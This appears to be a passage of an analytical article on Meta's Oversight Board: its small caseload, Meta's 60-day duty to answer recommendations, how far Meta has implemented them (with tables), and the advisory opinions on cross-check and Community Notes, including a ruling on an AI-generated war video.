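The more serious objection is that the Board decides very few cases. In 2024 it issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited). It received 558,235 cases that year, a third more than in 2023, or roughly 8,600 for every decision. In nearly half of the decisions, Meta had already conceded its mistake. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published in December 2025, counted more than 200 decisions in five years and called the caseload disappointingly small. It also criticized the Board for taking most of a year on some rulings.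 The Hun Sen ruling came 171 days after the speech, when most of the video's eventual viewers had probably already seen it.

In reply, the Board largely accepts the arithmetic. Paolo Carozza, another co-chair, told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on individual posts were very meaningful in themselves. In his view, a case matters when the Board uses it to press Meta on a wider problem.

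A 2022 case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia shows how this can work. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its systems remove matching copies automatically. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank, so the systems could remove every copy that anyone posted. The Board urged Meta to remove such mistakes from the banks quickly, and Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and a system to detect sudden spikes in wrongly matched content. Fixing a fault like this can protect far more posts than the Board could review individually. But the Board could only recommend the fix, so the reply to the objection about scale depends on recommendations that Meta is free to refuse.

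## Recommendations, policy advisory opinions and Meta's duty to respond

Meta can reject the Board's advice, but it has to consider it and respond publicly within 60 days. The Board can give this advice as recommendations in a case ruling or as a policy advisory opinion, which answers a question Meta has asked separately from any case.

### The duty to answer

Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025, Meta must send each recommendation or opinion through its official policy development process "or other appropriate channels". Meta chooses which route to use. When Harris presented the proposed Bylaws in 2020, he explained that some recommendations would need only minor changes, while complex ones would get a fuller analysis and more consultation. Meta must publish its response, with any follow-on actions, within 60 days of the Board's publication, and give regular updates after that.

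Meta logs its answers in a public table, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, under five labels:

- **Implementing in full:** Meta agrees and has carried out the recommendation or will do so.
- **Implementing in part:** Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do related work.
- **Assessing feasibility:** Meta has not decided.
- **Work Meta already does:** Meta considers its existing practice sufficient.
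- **No further action:** Meta refuses, because it finds the change unworkable or disagrees with it.

Some news summaries still give Meta's deadline for responding to a recommendation as 30 days, which was once correct. The proposed Bylaws of January 2020 set that limit, and the Oversight Board's Bylaws of October 2022 still gave Meta 30 days from receiving a recommendation. The Bylaws of February 2023 changed this to 60 days from publication, though Meta may already have been taking longer than 30 days in practice. When the Oversight Board announced the amendments, it presented them as a way to decide more cases faster and did not mention that they also doubled Meta's time to respond.

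### AI-generated media, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up an altered video of President Joe Biden. The video did not break Meta's manipulated media policy, which covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The Board urged Meta to rewrite the policy, and in April Meta announced it would label a much wider range of AI-generated video, audio and images. The Board lists labeling AI-created or altered content among its key recommendations that Meta adopted that year.

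A case from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran showed how little the labels could achieve. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, on 15 June, two days into the war, a user in the Philippines posted a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa on a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source. The video drew more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it, even though the news agency Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated.

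One user appealed to the Board. Meta told the Board that the video needed no label and did not break its misinformation rules, because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated, disabled three linked accounts for inauthenticity and engagement abuse, and removed the page along with the video. On 10 March 2026 the Board held that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label, but Meta had already taken the video down, so the Board's questions had more effect on this post than its ruling.

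The Board found that Meta labeled AI-generated videos only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or if someone escalated the post to Meta's content policy team, which rarely happened. It made seven recommendations, and Meta answered on 8 May, 59 days later.

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | No further action |
| Crisis misinformation checks that do not depend on outside partners | Work Meta already does |
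| Visible Content Credentials, a technical record of where a file came from | Implementing in part |
| Better tools for detecting AI-generated audio, video and images | Implementing in part |
| Origin data and invisible watermarks on the output of Meta's own AI tools | Implementing in part |
| Much more frequent use of "High Risk" labels | Assessing feasibility |
| A public explanation of penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing feasibility |

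Meta did not accept any of the seven recommendations in full. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, co-chair Khaled Mansour called the refusal of a separate standard "a missed opportunity for structural clarity" and said partial implementation was not good enough. Meta had defended its crisis procedures by citing lists of harmful claims that it reviews before critical events. Mansour replied that the lists help only in crises Meta can predict. His objection is strong, since the page spread its video while Meta's crisis protocol was already active.

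A separate standard might have made the rules easier to find, but it would not have put a label on the Haifa video. The recommendation on "High Risk" labels matters more for such posts, and Meta has not yet decided on it. Mansour wrote that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. The 60-day deadline does not prevent this, because Meta can meet it by answering that it is "assessing feasibility".

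### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

By 31 December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of them. Despite its title, the publication covers the second half of 2025, and a report on the first half of 2026 does not appear to have been published yet. Mansour says that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations "in full or in part" since 2021.

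Meta and the Board judge implementation separately. Meta calls a recommendation "complete" when it has finished what it promised in its response, which may be less than the Board asked for. The Board's Implementation Committee, made up of Board members, assesses implementation using public information and internal Meta data. According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the committee sorts recommendations into seven categories, including one for changes that Meta reports without publishing proof.

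*Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on this tracking work, gives the shares for the 242 recommendations the Board had issued by December 2023.

| The Board's assessment | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 17% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 10% |
| Meta reports progress | 33% |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 19% |
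| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 5% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed the recommendation | 15% |
| Awaiting a first response | 1% |

On the Board's stricter test, Meta had implemented 27% in full or in part. Mansour's 75% is almost certainly based on a looser test, which probably counts work in progress, as the Board's 2024 annual report did when it gave 74% for "implementation or progress". Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 66 entries as in progress or long term, about a fifth of the 326. Refusals and omissions up to December 2023 account for roughly another 15%. Unless Meta later reversed many of those, it could have finished at most about 65%, even in part, by the end of 2025.

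Meta and the Board can differ widely on what counts as implementing a recommendation, as two recommendations on research access show. The Board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's former tool for tracking public posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would consider this implemented once Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had received access in that time. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share any list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta closed that recommendation too, citing improvements and user feedback but no survey result.

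The Board began to attach explicit tests like these after some early misunderstandings. In a 2021 case about a claimed COVID-19 cure, it asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic. Meta responded by promising to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. The two later resolved the misunderstanding in conversation. The Board now tries to ask for one change per recommendation and to state what would prove that Meta has made it.

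It is easiest to verify that Meta has carried out a recommendation when it changes a published rule, because anyone can read the new text. A change in how reviewers or automated systems apply a rule can affect more people, but outsiders need internal data to confirm it. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta often hesitated to share such data over privacy and security concerns, and that in other cases it did not track what the Board wanted to know.

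### How a policy advisory opinion works

Only Meta can request a policy advisory opinion. The Board may refuse the request, but it cannot start an opinion itself. Recommendations in cases depend less on Meta, because a user's appeal can let the Board comment on a policy that Meta never asked about.

The Oversight Board described the procedure when it invited comments on cross-check, Meta's program of extra review for prominent users:

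1. Meta sends its request. A co-chair summarizes the issues for all members, who vote on whether to accept.
2. The co-chair appoints a committee of at least five members, taking volunteers first and filling any remaining places at random.
3. The committee questions Meta, commissions research from the Board's staff and consults outside groups. The Board also invites public comments.
4. The committee drafts policy options, and all members deliberate on them.
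5. A lead drafter writes the opinion, and the members approve or reject it by majority vote.
6. The Board publishes the opinion, and Meta has to respond.

The current Bylaws leave the procedure to the Board's Rulebook or to the co-chairs, so the details can change without an amendment. They require publication of both Meta's request and the Board's opinion, but set no deadline for the opinion.

### Cross-check

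The Board accepted the cross-check request in October 2021. Meta described the program as a safeguard against wrongly removing posts. When Meta's systems flagged a post by someone on a special list, such as an elected official, a journalist or an important business partner, additional reviewers examined it. Difficult cases could reach the company's leadership. Meta acknowledged that the program also helped it manage relationships with business partners.

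The lists contained more than 660,000 users, pages and other entities on 16 October 2021. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add names to them. Meta was also introducing a system to rank posts from all users for extra review, based on factors such as the likelihood of a mistake and how many people might see the post. The company had interviewed 14 people while developing this system, all from within the company.

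Meta asked how to balance consistent rules with flexibility, how to govern the lists, and what criteria should decide who went on them. In all three questions, Meta assumed that the program would continue. The Board went beyond these questions in its call for comments, asking also whether Meta needed such a system at all and how to stop it from protecting posts that broke the rules.

The Board published its opinion in December 2022, and Meta and the Board agreed on 90 days for the response. The Bylaws then in force gave 30 days and did not provide for extensions. A longer period was reasonable for a program of this size, but the agreement shows that the parties can treat the written deadline as negotiable. Meta agreed in March 2023 to modify the program.

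The Board returned to the subject without another request from Meta. It recommended that, where governments repress the media, Meta enroll pages and accounts engaged in journalism in its extra-review system, even if they have few followers. Meta responded in January 2026, agreeing in part.

### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users add context to public posts that may be misleading. Meta introduced the program in the United States and asked the Board about expanding it to other countries. The Board accepted the request on 19 November 2025. Meta said it wanted to know which factors to consider and how to weigh them against one another "in a scalable manner".

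The Board's opinion, published in March 2026, identified circumstances in which notes could contribute to real-world harm:

- repressive governments;
- deep divisions that drive political violence;
- large disinformation networks;
- high-risk elections;
- continuing crises or conflicts.

The Board distinguished between places where notes might cause or worsen harm and places where they might simply fail to correct false information. It said that Meta should not introduce notes in the first group until it can show that it has reduced the risk. In the second, Meta should proceed cautiously and delay the launch until tests show that its safeguards work. The Board added that one severe factor, or several moderate ones combined, could justify leaving a country out.

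According to its table, Meta responded to the advice on weighting on 5 June, more than 60 days after the end of March. The table includes no reason for the delay. The response was "implementing in part". Meta later announced that it would begin testing notes in 16 Latin American countries.

In a statement on 10 September, the co-chairs said the risk factors "certainly exist" in some of those countries (Oversight Board (2026)). They welcomed Meta's decision to test and monitor before a wider launch, but had not yet received the first report they had requested on its criteria for individual countries. They also wanted Meta, before expanding the program, to publish information on how it was performing in the United States and to give researchers access to its data.

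The co-chairs treated careful testing as consistent with the Board's advice, so the tests are not a clear rejection of it. But a test on a live service can do harm in a country with a volatile election or a violent conflict. Without Meta's analysis of each country, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta applied the Board's factors when it chose the 16 countries.

Meta's announcement had mentioned phasing out professional fact-checking, and the co-chairs also urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for it. Meta had told the Board that the two programs served different purposes, and the co-chairs pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

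### Meta's control over the questions

Meta had made the larger decision well before it asked for this opinion. On 7 January 2025, it announced that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, and it loosened its rules on hateful conduct. It did not ask the Board for an opinion on either change. Critics can fairly object that Meta consults the Board on how to carry out a policy after deciding on the policy itself. The Board's power to refuse a request does not address this objection, because it applies only to requests that Meta chooses to make.

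The Board could still comment on the January changes through its cases. It recommended that Meta assess how the new hateful conduct rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and people in global majority regions, reduce those risks, and report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta answered on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of these recommendations, and the same answer was still in its table a year later. The Board had also asked for continuing comparisons of Community Notes with fact-checking, and Meta was still assessing that request at the end of 2025.

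The Board has had more success with narrower requests. In early 2023, following a recommendation, Meta allowed Iranians to post the slogan "Marg bar Khamenei" (literally "Death to Khamenei") in the context of the protests then under way. Meta also reports that, following the Board's guidance, it made its notices more specific when it removes content after a government report. By Meta's own measurements, notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Both changes affect what users can say or know, and Meta had no obligation to make either.

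Public replies help the Board even when Meta refuses a recommendation, because they record Meta's position at a given date, and the Board can challenge that position in a later case. They put less pressure on Meta when it has already publicly committed to a new direction, as it had in January 2025. Meta's acceptance of a recommendation also doesn't make the change permanent. After an earlier case about protests in Russia, Meta introduced a prompt that let users correct a post themselves. When the Board later asked for a similar prompt for hateful conduct, it acknowledged that the original might no longer be in effect. Meta agreed in February 2026 to implement the new recommendation in full.
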